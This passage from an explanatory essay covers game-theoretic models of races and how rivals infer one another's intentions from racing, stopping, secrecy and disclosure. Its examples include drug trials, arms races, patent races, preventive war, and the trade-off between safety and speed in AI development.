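| Same mechanism only | bad news about the technology | up 18% |
| Both | less competition and bad news | more than doubled |

The bad news clearly outweighed the benefit of having one fewer competitor. Losing a competitor made firms less likely to abandon their own projects only when the failed drug used a different mechanism and few other competitors remained. Firms with projects in the final stage of trials reacted less to every kind of failure, as one would expect if they relied more on their own results.

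In one of Krieger's examples, Incyte announced in 2018 that a cancer drug had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of a drug with the same mechanism and cited the competitor's failure as a reason. Bristol-Myers stopped three trials of its own.

Competitors usually learn more from a failed trial than from a silent exit, because firms often announce whether the problem was safety or effectiveness. Krieger also studied failures rather than persistence. But if a competitor's failure should make a firm less confident in a technology, then a period without any failure should make it slightly more confident. In his model, when no competitor fails, a firm becomes more confident that its drug will work, but it also expects to share the market with more competitors. It may therefore give up the drug despite its increased confidence.

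Drug companies often have many competitors, whereas most of these models have only two firms. Murto and Valimaki model a market that many firms have entered without knowing whether it is viable. Each firm gathers its own evidence while it stays and watches which others leave. One firm's exit can influence many others, and may be partly a response to earlier exits. If two competitors leave because a third did, the three exits should count for less than three independent decisions to quit.

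## Judging whether a rival would ever stop

In the races described so far, a racer leaves when staying is no longer worthwhile. But some racers dislike the race itself and would stop if their rival did. While the race lasts, a reluctant racer looks just like one that would never stop, since both keep going. Telling them apart matters because restraint may end a race with a reluctant rival but lets a determined one win.

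### Greed and fear

In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, Kydd (1997) divides the states in an arms race into greedy ones, which want to expand, and security seekers, which only want to be safe. A security seeker may still arm out of fear. Each state gathers private intelligence about the other's aims, and because intelligence is sometimes wrong, one peaceful state can come to fear another. A state therefore has to guess both what its rival wants and what its rival believes about it.

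A build-up is far more alarming to a state that thinks its rival has little reason to fear it. Suppose that 30 of every 100 states are greedy and always build weapons, while the other 70 seek security and build only if they are afraid. If 90% of the security seekers are afraid, 63 of them build, as do the 30 greedy states, so a build-up raises the probability that the rival is greedy only from 30% to 32%. If 20% are afraid, only 14 of them build, and the probability rises to 68%.

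States can easily misjudge how threatening they look. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) gives two examples from the dispute over Taiwan. When Nancy Pelosi visited the island as Speaker of the US House of Representatives, most Americans thought the visit was consistent with the status quo, but China saw it as a significant escalation. When China's defence minister said that his country would fight to the end if Taiwan seceded, Americans took this as an escalation, while China thought it was restating its position. A state that believes it has kept to the status quo will find it hard to see that its rival is responding out of fear.

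Kydd shows that build-ups can make states more suspicious of each other even when they reason without psychological bias. If striking first brings an advantage, this suspicion can lead to war between two states that only want security. But states can also reassure each other. In the example above, a state that doesn't build proves that it isn't greedy. Kydd finds that weak states, and states that would lose a lot from racing and war, are especially likely to show their good intentions this way.

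Like the signals of strength that Fearon describes, restraint has to involve a sacrifice that a greedy state would be unwilling to make. But a concession that leaves a state defenceless is too dangerous to make, so Kydd concludes that the risk has to be neither too small nor too large. Scholars disagree about how often such a concession exists. According to Yoder and Haynes (2020), offensive realists think states have to assume the worst about each other, while their critics think peaceful states should always be able to find a suitable signal.

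A state that does not want to expand its territory might still race for reasons other than fear. In Kydd's *Arms Races and Arms Control*, races arise when two states have a conflict of interest and at least one may be unable to bear the cost of more weapons. A state might then race to find out whether its rival can keep up. Evidence that the rival could afford to continue might stop it, but reassurance would do little.

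### A race toward a shared disaster

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* examines when rivals would stop a race that endangered both. Two firms develop a technology at the same fixed speed. Each firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. Development also risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk depends only on how advanced the leading firm's technology is, and it disappears once both firms stop. They can then keep earning money from what they have already built, but neither can ever resume development.

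Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm's own progress raises its profit by 10% a year and its rival's progress lowers it by 5%. The risk of disaster starts at 2% a year and grows at a continuously compounded rate of 20% a year. Racing together raises each firm's profit by only 5% a year. If the firms could agree on when to stop, they would therefore stop after about 4.6 years, when the risk reached 5% a year and further profit was no longer worth the danger.

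To work out how far the firms would go without an agreement, Fudenberg and Koh imagine a firm that always believes its rival is about to stop. At every moment, this benchmark firm compares stopping now with continuing alone while its rival's technology stays the same. It expects to gain the full 10% a year and lose nothing to its rival, so it stops only when the risk reaches 10%, after about eight years. By then the chance that disaster has already struck is 33%, compared with 14% when the firms would have agreed to stop. Until it stops, the benchmark firm is always wrong about its rival and overestimates what it would gain by continuing.

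Real firms never go past the benchmark firm's stopping point if each knows that its rival is rational and would immediately see it stop. Suppose both have reached that point and one stops. Its rival sees this and is now in the position the benchmark firm imagined, with the other firm's technology frozen. Carrying on isn't worthwhile even then, so the rival stops too. Each firm therefore knows that it can end the race by stopping. If it carried on, it would do even worse than the benchmark firm expects, because its rival would be advancing too.

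The firms also never stop before the point at which a monopolist would. In this example, the two points coincide, so the race always lasts about eight years. When they differ, the firms either stop together at the later point or stop one after the other before it. They can't stop together any earlier, because each would rather let the other stop and then continue alone for a while. So a firm that continues for a time after its rival stops may still be willing to stop.

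Racing during the first eight years doesn't show whether a firm would stop later, because every rational firm races in that period, even one that would have signed an agreement to stop after 4.6 years.

This result assumes that the danger ends when development stops. Suppose instead that the risk stays at the level it has reached, and that the firms discount future profits at 10% a year. Stopping then only keeps the risk from growing. With the numbers above, the firms happen to stop at about the same time, eight years in. But if we add a constant risk of 5% a year, they stop later, at about ten years, whereas they would stop earlier, at 4.6 years, if stopping removed the danger. Fudenberg and Koh explain that firms already facing a severe risk have less future profit to protect. A rival that seems reckless may therefore think it has little left to lose.

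### When a firm learns of a stop too late

Fudenberg and Koh next assume a random delay before each firm learns that its rival has stopped. A firm that has heard nothing doesn't know whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped.

They study a technology that is already so dangerous that each firm would rather stop if its rival did. If we treat their unit of time as a year, disaster strikes at an average rate of once a year, a firm's own progress raises its profit by 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers it by 25%, and firms discount future profits at 10%. With an average delay of two years, their formulas give these values, in multiples of current annual profit:

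| What happens | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10.00 |
| The rival stops now, and the firm races until it finds out | 5.45 |
| The firm stops now, and the rival races until it finds out | 3.24 |
| Both race for ever | 1.18 |
| The firm stops now, and the rival never does | 0.74 |

A firm that stops first loses ground and still faces the danger until its rival notices. If the average delay is more than 15 years, stopping first is worth less than racing for ever. Endless racing is then an equilibrium, because each firm expects the other to race until it hears of a stop, so neither stops. Disaster is certain, even though each firm knows that the other would stop if it heard that its rival had. Stopping together immediately also remains an equilibrium, but nothing in the firms' behaviour would move them from one equilibrium to the other.

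The 15-year limit is long because racing forever is worth little when disaster is likely within a year or two. If the risk were only just high enough to make both firms want to stop, the limit would be about five years. The firms can tolerate a longer delay when the technology is more dangerous.

With shorter delays, the race always ends in this example. But each firm would rather stop second, which is worth 5.45, than first, which is worth 3.24, so the race becomes a war of attrition. It doesn't last long if firms learn of stops quickly, because the advantage of stopping second is then small, while every additional month of racing endangers both firms. Fudenberg and Koh prove, for a broader range of cases, that the expected time spent racing past the benchmark firm's stopping point approaches zero as the delay does.

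### Learning that a rival is committed

So far, each firm has known that its rival is rational. Now suppose the rival might be a committed racer, which never stops whatever the other firm does. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "crazy type", but a sane firm that thought the danger was imaginary would behave the same way.

Let p be the initial probability that the rival is rational. If the firm has heard nothing after some time, Bayes' rule gives

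P(committed, given silence) = (1 − p) / [(1 − p) + p × q]

where q is the probability that a firm would have heard nothing by now from a rational rival. That rival might still be racing, or it might have stopped without the news getting through. If rational rivals ever stop, q falls over time, and the probability that a silent rival is committed rises.

How quickly it rises depends on when a rational rival is supposed to stop. Here are three cases in which the firm initially thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is committed:

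| Years without news of a stop | Rational rivals stop at once, but news takes a year on average | Half of the remaining rational rivals stop each year, and news is immediate | Rational rivals never stop first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 23% | 18% | 10% |
| 3 | 69% | 47% | 10% |
| 5 | 94% | 78% | 10% |

In the last column, five years of racing are no evidence that the rival is committed, because a rational rival would have raced too. A firm that treated those years as proof of bad intentions would be wrong, and its rival could make the same mistake about it.

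### How much trust is enough

A firm considering whether to stop has to allow for the possibility that its rival never will. It can instead keep racing until it hears that its rival has stopped. Doing so protects it against a rival committed to racing, but prolongs the danger if the rival is rational and has already stopped.

With an average delay of two years, the values in the earlier table give these expected payoffs:

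| Chance that the rival is rational | Stop now, if a rational rival also stops now | Wait for news, if a rational rival stops now | Stop first, if a rational rival follows on hearing the news | Race for ever, if nobody stops first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.20 | 1.39 | 0.87 | 1.18 |
| 12% | 1.85 | 1.69 | 1.04 | 1.18 |
| 30% | 3.52 | 2.46 | 1.49 | 1.18 |

If the chance is 5%, a firm does better by waiting even if it expects a rational rival to stop immediately. Both firms reason this way, so neither stops and disaster is certain. This is the only equilibrium whenever the chance is below about 8.7%.

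When the chance is 12%, a firm will stop if it expects a rational rival to stop at the same time. But if it expects everyone to race, it will race too, because stopping first is worth only 1.04. Both outcomes are possible when the chance is between 8.7% and 17.4%, and which one occurs depends on what the firms expect of each other. A longer race does not correct a pessimistic expectation, because nobody learns anything when everyone is expected to race.

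Above 17.4%, a firm would rather stop first than race for ever against a rival that is waiting for news. Endless racing by everyone is therefore no longer an equilibrium. There may still be equilibria in which each rational firm has some chance of never stopping, but Fudenberg and Koh put an upper limit on how often two rational firms would then race for ever. The limit is

(boundary odds / odds that a rival is rational)²

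The boundary of 17.4% corresponds to odds of about 0.21. Suppose a rival is equally likely to be rational or committed, so the starting odds are 1, and a rational rival races for ever with probability s. After a long silence, the odds that a rival still racing is rational fall toward s. If s were above 0.21, the odds would stay high enough for the other firm to stop first, ending the race. Two rational firms can therefore both race for ever only if each does so with probability 0.21 or less, so the chance that both do is at most 0.21², or about 4%. If each firm is instead 90% likely to be rational, the starting odds are 9 and that chance is at most about 0.05%.

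These limits apply only to pairs of rational firms. If each firm is 90% likely to be rational, 19% of pairs include at least one committed racer, which will keep racing until disaster strikes. Trust can end a race only when both firms are willing to stop but keep racing because each fears that the other is unwilling.

The low percentages also depend on the assumed danger. In this example, stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing forever, so a small chance of success justifies a large risk. Firms that saw less danger, or expected more profit from racing alone, would need more trust in their rival before stopping.

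### Why faster news can prevent an early stop

When firms can learn more quickly that a rival has stopped, stopping first becomes more attractive, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But waiting also becomes more attractive, because a firm can keep racing for protection and still stop soon after its rival does, so faster learning is not certain to help.

Suppose there is an 8.3% chance that a rival is rational and news takes an average of three years to arrive. If a firm expects a rational rival to stop now, stopping as well is worth 1.51 and waiting is worth 1.46, so both can stop now. If the delay falls to one year, waiting is worth 1.65 and the firms no longer stop together. Stopping first is worth only 1.07, still less than racing for ever, so disaster is certain. If the delay falls to six months, stopping first is worth 1.20, slightly more than the 1.18 from racing for ever,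 so a firm may stop and wait for its rival to follow.

In this example, the chance of an early stop disappears when the delay falls below about 2.3 years, and stopping first becomes worthwhile when the delay falls below about seven months. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore leave both firms worse off.

Faster detection also has limited benefits. Fudenberg and Koh's upper limit on the chance that two rational firms race for ever is 90% when news is delayed by six months and 30% when it is immediate. These are limits rather than predictions, but they show that quick detection can't fully make up for very low trust.

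### Saying that one would stop

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that, but that an agreement would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* uses their answers to introduce its analysis.

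Nobody could have inferred this conditional intention from the companies' racing, because a company that would pause if everyone else did keeps going while its competitors do, just as a company that would never pause does.

The statements are also weak evidence of intention, because they are easy to make and even a committed racer would want its competitors to believe a pause is possible. But statements may still help when the firms already trust each other enough for either outcome to occur. A firm that sees a 12% chance that its rival is rational will stop if it expects a rational rival to stop at the same time. A public proposal to stop on a particular date could create that expectation even if it convinced no one that committed racers are less common.

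By September 2026 the idea had gained more public support. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Amodei then advocated slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon backed the idea.

A slowdown of this kind is easier to try than the permanent stop in *Racing to Ruin*, because a company that had misjudged its rivals could speed up again. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. If the danger of getting ahead of safety research is low, racing is the only equilibrium among strategies that depend on the firms' current positions. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and slowing down can be equilibria, and at high levels, both firms racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium. Faster safety research and greater patience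 make slowing down easier to sustain. In this setting, a firm that keeps racing may be committed, see little danger, or merely expect its rival to race.

### The race as a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the United States and China are in a similar position over superintelligence. They accept, for the sake of argument, the usual assumptions behind racing, which are that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They argue that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous. A state about to fall permanently behind might attack its rival's data centres. A system powerful enough to defeat any army would be catastrophic if its developers lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower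 their own country's democratic institutions.

If the dangers are large enough, each state would prefer not to build superintelligence as long as the other doesn't either. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in contrast to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would race even if it knew that the other would hold back. In their numerical example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table prints these last two payoffs the other way round, which would make holding back the better choice whatever the other state did.)

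A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability q expects a payoff of 10q from holding back and 2q + (1 − q) from racing. It should therefore hold back if q is above 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could survive even if each side could only imperfectly verify the other's compliance. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, q would have to be above 50%.

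Another of their examples shows how little racing reveals about a state's aims. In it, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built. It also thinks that if it held back, there is a 20% chance that China would build one, which it considers just as bad. So it races, although it would prefer that nobody did. It would stop if it came to think that the chance of China going ahead was below 10%. An observer who knew these preferences could infer from America's racing that it distrusted China, but not that it wanted to dominate the world. Like Kydd's states, China would have to judge a rival's aims from an act that fear alone would explain.

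Katzke and Futerman add that two rational states could establish trust just by showing each other that they are rational. *Racing to Ruin* suggests that this is too optimistic. When firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, endless racing can be an equilibrium even if they all know the others are rational. The simple payoff table also leaves out the option of waiting. If the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's example had to choose once and for all between stopping now and racing forever, stopping would be worthwhile for each with only a 5% chance that its rival would stop too. If they can wait for news, with an average delay of two years, the chance needed rises to almost 9%.

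A more basic objection is that the race may not be a trust dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* describes the trust dilemma as one of four possible situations. Which one the states face depends on how far apart they are, how much the winner gains, how uncertain the technology is and how bad a loss of control would be. If both states think that losing control would be bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If they are nearly level and less worried, both race, although both might prefer a joint pause. In the remaining situation, the leader pauses because it has the most to lose, while the state behind it races because it sees a chance to overtake.

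Reassurance works only in a trust dilemma. In Katzke and Futerman's example, if winning alone were worth 12 instead of 2, a state would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back. The trailing state in the lopsided case would also race, because the leader's pause is an opportunity for it. Outsiders can't distinguish such a state from one that races only out of distrust. To find out which kind it faces, a rival would have to stop, convince the state that it had stopped, and see whether the state kept racing.

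## How hiding or showing progress changes the inference

Andrew Wiles worked on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in secret for eight years. Every six months he published one of his old papers so that other mathematicians would not guess what he was doing, which made his publications misleading evidence of his progress. Akcigit and Liu (2013), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, use the story to show how competition drives researchers into secrecy.

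Racers who know that others are watching choose what to reveal. If a rival stays silent, an observer can still use Bayes' rule by comparing the probability of silence given good results with the probability of silence given poor results. But these probabilities now depend on what a rival would gain by hiding its results in each case.

### Silence in a race to publish

In *Preemption Games with Private Information*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011) study two firms that each improve an invention in secret. Improvements arrive at random, and either firm can end the race at any time by patenting what it has. A firm that waits may get a more valuable patent, but it keeps paying for research and its rival may patent first. While it waits, it learns nothing about its rival except that the rival hasn't patented yet.

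Suppose that a rival makes one improvement a year on average and will patent as soon as it has three. If it hasn't patented, it has two at most, and the longer it has been working, the more likely it is to have exactly two:

| Years without a patent | Chance that the rival is one improvement away from patenting |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 53% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 10 | 82% |

In Moscarini and Squintani's research race, a long wait without a success makes both firms doubt the project. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, both firms know that improvements will keep coming, so a long wait suggests that the rival is about to act. Each firm therefore becomes willing to patent a less valuable invention as time passes. Each also expects the other to lower its standard, which makes waiting even riskier. In the equilibrium they describe, the standard falls steadily toward the level a firm would choose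 if it were sure that its rival's next improvement, however small, would end the race.

If the firms could see each other's progress, they would immediately lower their standards for what to patent. A firm that saw its rival about to patent would want to patent first, and the rival, foreseeing this, would want to move earlier still. Secrecy slows this process because neither firm knows how close the other is, so the race lasts longer on average and the firms hold out for better inventions. Two firms that shared their information and profits would wait even longer, at least if the loser's profit didn't depend on the quality of the winner's invention. Stronger patent rights can also delay patents because they raise the value of waiting for another improvement.

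In *Potential Competition in Preemption Games*, a firm also doesn't know whether it has a rival until the rival acts. A long silence may mean that a rival is nearly ready or that nobody else is working on the problem, and the pressure to act no longer simply grows with time.

Secrecy can also shorten a race. *The Effects of Rivalry on Scientific Progress under Public vs Private Learning* (Hoppe-Wewetzer, Katsenos and Ozdenoren, 2023) models two scientists who don't know whether a breakthrough is possible. Each runs a series of experiments, which can fail, give a minor result or, if the project is promising, give a breakthrough. Whoever publishes first gets all the credit.

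Each minor result makes it less likely that the project is promising. Suppose the project is promising with probability 0.5, and a promising project turns a fifth of its successful experiments into breakthroughs. A scientist with five minor results and no breakthrough should lower that probability to about 0.25. If the scientist can see that the rival has the same results, the probability should fall to about 0.10. A scientist who can't see the rival's results doesn't know which estimate is closer to the truth.

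If every experiment produced at least a minor result, secrecy would make no difference. A scientist with a breakthrough would publish it immediately, so silence would reveal that every experiment so far had given a minor result. When experiments often fail, a silent rival may have many minor results or none, so its silence reveals much less. Hoppe-Wewetzer and colleagues find that sharing results can then keep both scientists working longer, because both can decide from the same information. This happens when a breakthrough may well be impossible, when breakthroughs are rare even in a promising project, and when experiments often produce nothing. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's race, by contrast, nobody doubts that the work will pay off, so sharing only makes the firms more afraid of each other.

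Firms have a reason to hide failures. In Akcigit and Liu's model, two firms start on a risky line of research that may be a dead end. A firm that discovers the dead end tells nobody and moves to a safer project, leaving its competitor to waste time on the risky one.

Silence can also make a firm abandon good research. Suppose the risky line is equally likely to be good or a dead end, and each firm takes two years on average to find out which. A firm that finds the line is good patents its discovery, and a firm that finds a dead end keeps quiet. If two years pass without a patent from its competitor, a firm that has no answer of its own should lower its belief that the line is good from 50% to 27%. It may then abandon the line, even though the competitor may not have an answer yet either. If the two firms shared their findings, it would know that the competitor had no answer, and its belief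 would stay at 50%. Akcigit and Liu show that when a firm leaves too early in this way, it is always the less productive one.

### What a patent gives away

A firm that makes progress during a race can sometimes profit by announcing it. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, study two firms racing to develop a product such as a vaccine. Each firm can use an existing technology or first search for a faster one, as some vaccine makers did with messenger RNA. A firm that finds the faster technology can patent it and sell its competitor a licence, but patenting reveals the discovery, and the competitor can then change its plans.

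Suppose development takes 2.5 years on average with the old technology and one year with the new, which also takes a year on average to discover. If one firm already has the new technology and its rival keeps searching for it, the rival wins only 25% of the time. The rival would have a 29% chance if it gave up the search and developed the product with the old technology. But it has no reason to switch immediately unless it knows that the first firm has the new technology.

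This makes a patent less attractive. The competitor won't accept a licence that leaves it worse off than going back to the old technology, so the patent holder can keep only the equivalent of a 71% chance of the prize. If it conceals its discovery instead, it has a 75% chance for as long as the competitor keeps searching. Licensing ends the race sooner, which saves both firms money, but that saving matters less as the prize grows. With these numbers, concealment is more profitable once the prize is worth more than about 13 times a firm's yearly research costs.

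This calculation assumes that the competitor never gives up the search on its own, and that a firm can keep using a secret technology even if someone else later patents it. Many legal systems give prior users some protection of this kind. Kim and Poggi find that firms conceal their discoveries when the prize is large and this protection is strong. In that case, the absence of a patent is poor evidence that a competitor lacks the technology.

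### Keeping a rival guessing about arms

States have a further reason for secrecy, because a rival's beliefs about their strength affect what it will offer them. According to Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Meirowitz and Sartori argue in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (2008) that states prefer to keep their capabilities private because they get better terms that way, even though the uncertainty makes war more likely.

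The earlier example of the risk-return trade-off shows why a weak state might want to hide its weakness. A strong rival would accept an offer of at least 0.65 of the prize, and a weak one at least 0.15. An offerer that thinks its rival is 80% likely to be strong offers 0.65, because either type would accept it. A weak rival therefore receives 0.65, but it would have received only 0.15 if inspectors had shown that it was weak.

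A strong rival could expose the weak ones by proving its own strength, because the offerer would then suspect any rival that stayed silent of being weak. In this example, though, it gains nothing by doing so, because it gets the equivalent of 0.65 whether it accepts the generous offer or fights. If it stays silent, the weak rivals aren't exposed. A less cautious offerer risks war. If it thinks the rival is only 60% likely to be strong, it offers 0.15, and 60% of the time there is a war that an inspection would have prevented.

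A state has more reason to show its weapons when its rival doubts that it can afford to keep racing, as in the kind of race Kydd describes in *Arms Races and Arms Control* (2000). It would then try to look as though it could race for years, even if it couldn't. The model supports the common complaint that arms control agreements are hardest to reach when states need them most.

### Estimating how long a rival still needs

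A state that sees a rival developing a new weapon may care less about how strong the rival is today than about how soon it will finish. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model one state trying to build nuclear weapons and another that may attack to prevent it. The builder must complete an early stage and then a final stage, and chance determines how long each takes. The other state sometimes receives an accurate report of the builder's stage, but often hears nothing. It learns immediately if the builder succeeds.

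Unless the two sides have a deal, the observer doesn't reward restraint, so the builder always carries on. Bas and Coe point out that evidence of continuing work doesn't help the observer estimate the builder's progress, because the builder would be working at either stage. The observer has to rely on stage reports and on how long it has gone without receiving one.

Let ε be the chance that the builder completes the early stage in a given year, and λ the chance that it completes the final stage once it has reached it. A builder that completes the early stage can also complete the final stage in the same year. Suppose the observer knew that the builder was in the early stage i years ago and has heard nothing since. Then

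P(final stage, given no report) = S / [(1 − ε)^i + S]

Here (1 − ε)^i is the chance that the builder is still in the early stage. S is the chance that it has completed the early stage but not the weapon, and equals the sum of ε(1 − ε)^(i − j)(1 − λ)^j over j from 1 to i.

With an ε of 0.3, the estimate depends heavily on how hard the final stage is:

| Years without a report | Hard final stage (λ = 0.1) | Easy final stage (λ = 0.5) |
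|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 18% |
| 3 | 60% | 32% |
| 5 | 77% | 38% |
| Very many | nearly 100% | 43% |

If the final stage is easy, a builder that had reached it would probably have finished by now, and the observer would know. The lack of a finished weapon is therefore good evidence that the builder is still in the early stage. If the final stage is hard, the lack of a weapon is much less reassuring.

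Suppose the observer will attack once it thinks the builder is at least 65% likely to be in the final stage. If that stage is easy, the observer attacks only if it gets a report that the builder has reached it. If that stage is hard, the observer attacks after four years without a report, when its estimate is 70%. The builder has a 30% chance of still being in the early stage at that point, and Bas and Coe call the war "mistaken" if it is. But a report in the third year that the builder was still in the early stage would have reset the estimate to zero. A crisis can therefore grow for years and then disappear, although the builder has behaved the same way throughout.

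The builder's response to an offer can also reveal its progress. In Slantchev and Tarar's model, only a weak rival accepts a low offer, whereas in Bas and Coe's, a builder in the final stage accepts any terms, because a war would deprive it of a weapon it expects to have soon. A builder in the early stage has less to gain by waiting and may refuse terms that are bad enough. If the observer offered such terms, a builder that accepted them would reveal that it was close to success, and the observer would attack. A builder that refused would start a war itself. In equilibrium, the observer therefore never makes an offer that only a builder in the final stage would accept.

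Better monitoring can backfire here, as faster news of a rival's stop sometimes did in the race toward disaster. Suppose the final stage is hard, and the chance of getting a report in a given year rises from 20% to 80%. If the observer attacks only when a report shows the builder has reached the final stage, the builder's chance of getting the weapon falls from 36% to 12%. But if the observer attacks after any year without a report that the builder is still in the early stage, better monitoring raises the builder's chance from 3.5% to 6.8%, because the observer gets reassuring reports more often and waits another year. These figures hold the observer's patience fixed, but in the full model better monitoring usually makes the observer more patient.

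The observer's patience also explains why help with the final stage can hurt the builder. If that stage becomes much easier, the observer usually attacks sooner, and Bas and Coe find that the builder's overall chance of getting the weapon tends to fall. By the same logic, an outsider that sabotages a programme to slow it down may make the builder more likely to succeed.

Bas and Coe tested the model on historical nuclear programmes. They counted a programme as close to success if an intelligence estimate's most likely range for time to completion started at four years or less. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* reports that the likelihood of a preventive attack was about 6% when success seemed that close and 1.9% when it seemed further off. It also reports that governments were more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider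 an attack when success seemed close. Emery-Xu and colleagues take the finding to show that the estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than the mere existence of a weapons programme does.

The evidence is stronger on whether states consider an attack than on whether they carry one out, because attacks are rare. Bas and Coe also had to guess partly at what observers believed. They had hardly any intelligence estimates from governments other than the United States, so they often used American estimates even when the likely attacker was another country. Two well-known Israeli attacks, on Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981 and on Syria's nuclear programme in 2007, fit the model poorly. Bas and Coe classify both programmes as far from success because neither country had finished building a suitable reactor.

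A deal can sometimes replace an attack. In a later paper, Bas and Coe find that states are most likely to agree to stop a nuclear programme when it is rudimentary or when others think it is close to success, and less likely in between. The later deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects one will refuse an early deal. An observer could easily mistake this refusal for a determination to get the bomb no matter what.

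### When each side can see how far ahead the other is

Emery-Xu and colleagues ask whether rivals would race more safely if they knew each other's capabilities. In their model, two states compete to build a dangerous technology, such as a biological weapon or a powerful AI system. Each state has a fixed capability and chooses how much of it to give up for safety. Its performance in the race is its capability minus its safety level. The safety level runs from 0 to 1 and is also the probability that the state, if it won, could use the technology without causing a disaster.

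A state gets 1 if it wins and avoids disaster, and 0 if either side causes one. If its rival wins and avoids disaster, it gets 1 − η, where η measures the enmity between them. Its chance of winning is

P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead))

where the lead is its performance minus its rival's, and m is the decisiveness of the race. Decisiveness is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. It is low when success depends mostly on luck, and high when researchers know what they have to do, as they might when improving an existing technology.

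Here is what decisiveness does when enmity is 0.9. The last column applies to two states that have the same capability and know it:

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Chance of disaster between known equals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% |
| 3 | 57% | 26% |
| 10 | 73% | 78% |
| 50 | 99% | 96% |

When a small lead hardly matters, neither state gives up any safety to get one. When a small lead nearly guarantees victory, each keeps cutting safety to get ahead, and they end up level but with almost no safety left.

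If one state is well ahead and both know it, the leader can be careful and still win. Suppose the state with the better performance always wins. With an enmity of 0.9, a safe victory by the leader is worth only 0.1 to the laggard, so the laggard would rather win with slightly more than a tenth of the leader's safety than let the leader win. The leader has to cut its own safety until the laggard could overtake it only by going below a tenth of the leader's level. A leader that is 0.9 or more ahead doesn't need to cut its safety at all.

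A state that knows only its own capability has to guess whether it is ahead. The stronger it is, the likelier it is to be the leader, so strong states choose more safety and weak ones take more risks. Suppose each state's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 3. The effect of making capabilities public then depends on the pair:

| Capabilities of the two states | Chance of disaster if each knows only its own | Chance of disaster if both are public |
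|---|---|---|
| 2.5 and 2.4 | 0% | 89% |
| 1.2 and 0.1 | 37% | 0% |

The two strong states were safe because each thought it was probably well ahead. With disclosure, they learn that they are almost level, and each cuts safety to compete. In the unequal pair, the leader was cutting safety because it feared a stronger rival, and it learns from disclosure that it has none. Both strong states would therefore do better if their capabilities stayed secret, while disclosure would help both states in the unequal pair. But a state can't tell which kind of pair it is in until it learns its rival's capability. Across all possible pairs, disclosure raises the chance of disaster from 13% to 27%.

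In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race of this kind in which the best performer always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that this model makes public information more dangerous than private information when enmity is high, and they show that lower decisiveness can reverse this. In their main example, where capabilities run from 0 to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public information is more dangerous only when decisiveness is above about 6. As decisiveness falls, states that know the race is close quickly become more careful, because a small lead is no longer worth much. States that know only their own capability adjust more slowly.

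The model also includes races in which the states don't even know their own capability. These are never more dangerous than races in which each state knows its own capability. A state that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind can't tell whether cutting safety would help it.

In these models, both states always race, and each chooses its level of safety once, before seeing the other act, so neither learns anything from seeing the other race. The states also don't choose whether to disclose their capabilities. The results therefore show how disclosure would change a race, but not what a state should conclude when its rival volunteers information or refuses an inspection.

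Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the results with historical cases. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States learned that it was slightly behind, made its own satellite a priority and launched one four months later. South Africa built its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and had five more by 1990 without setting off a race. This is weak evidence that secrecy prevented a race, because none of South Africa's neighbours was close to building a bomb. Decisiveness is also hard to measure. Emery-Xu and colleagues infer it from how confidently people at the time predicted success, as they do for the wartime bomb projects.

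## Why real actors may fail to draw the inference

When two confident rivals find each other willing to race, both should usually become less confident, but real governments and firms may not. Sometimes they have a sound reason, because they think the rival has the wrong theory or doubt that it knows what they know. In other cases they fail to consider what a rival's actions imply about what it knows, a mistake that economists can study in a laboratory.

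### Different theories of the same facts

Two firms may pursue the same goal by different methods, each thinking there is a 70% chance that its own method is the better one. Neither has secret evidence. Both have read the same papers but weigh them differently, and each knows what the other thinks. When the second firm keeps racing, the first learns nothing, because it already knew that the second believed in its method and expected it to race. Both can stay at 70% indefinitely, even though their estimates add up to 140%. Aumann's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes a common prior, which the firms don't have.

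Smith and Stam (2004), in *Bargaining and the Nature of War*, built a theory of war on disagreements of this kind. In their model, two nations have different priors about which would win a war fought to a decisive end. The war is a random walk in which each battle moves the nations a step toward one side's victory, and they can bargain along the way. Both nations see each battle's result, so fighting gives them shared evidence.

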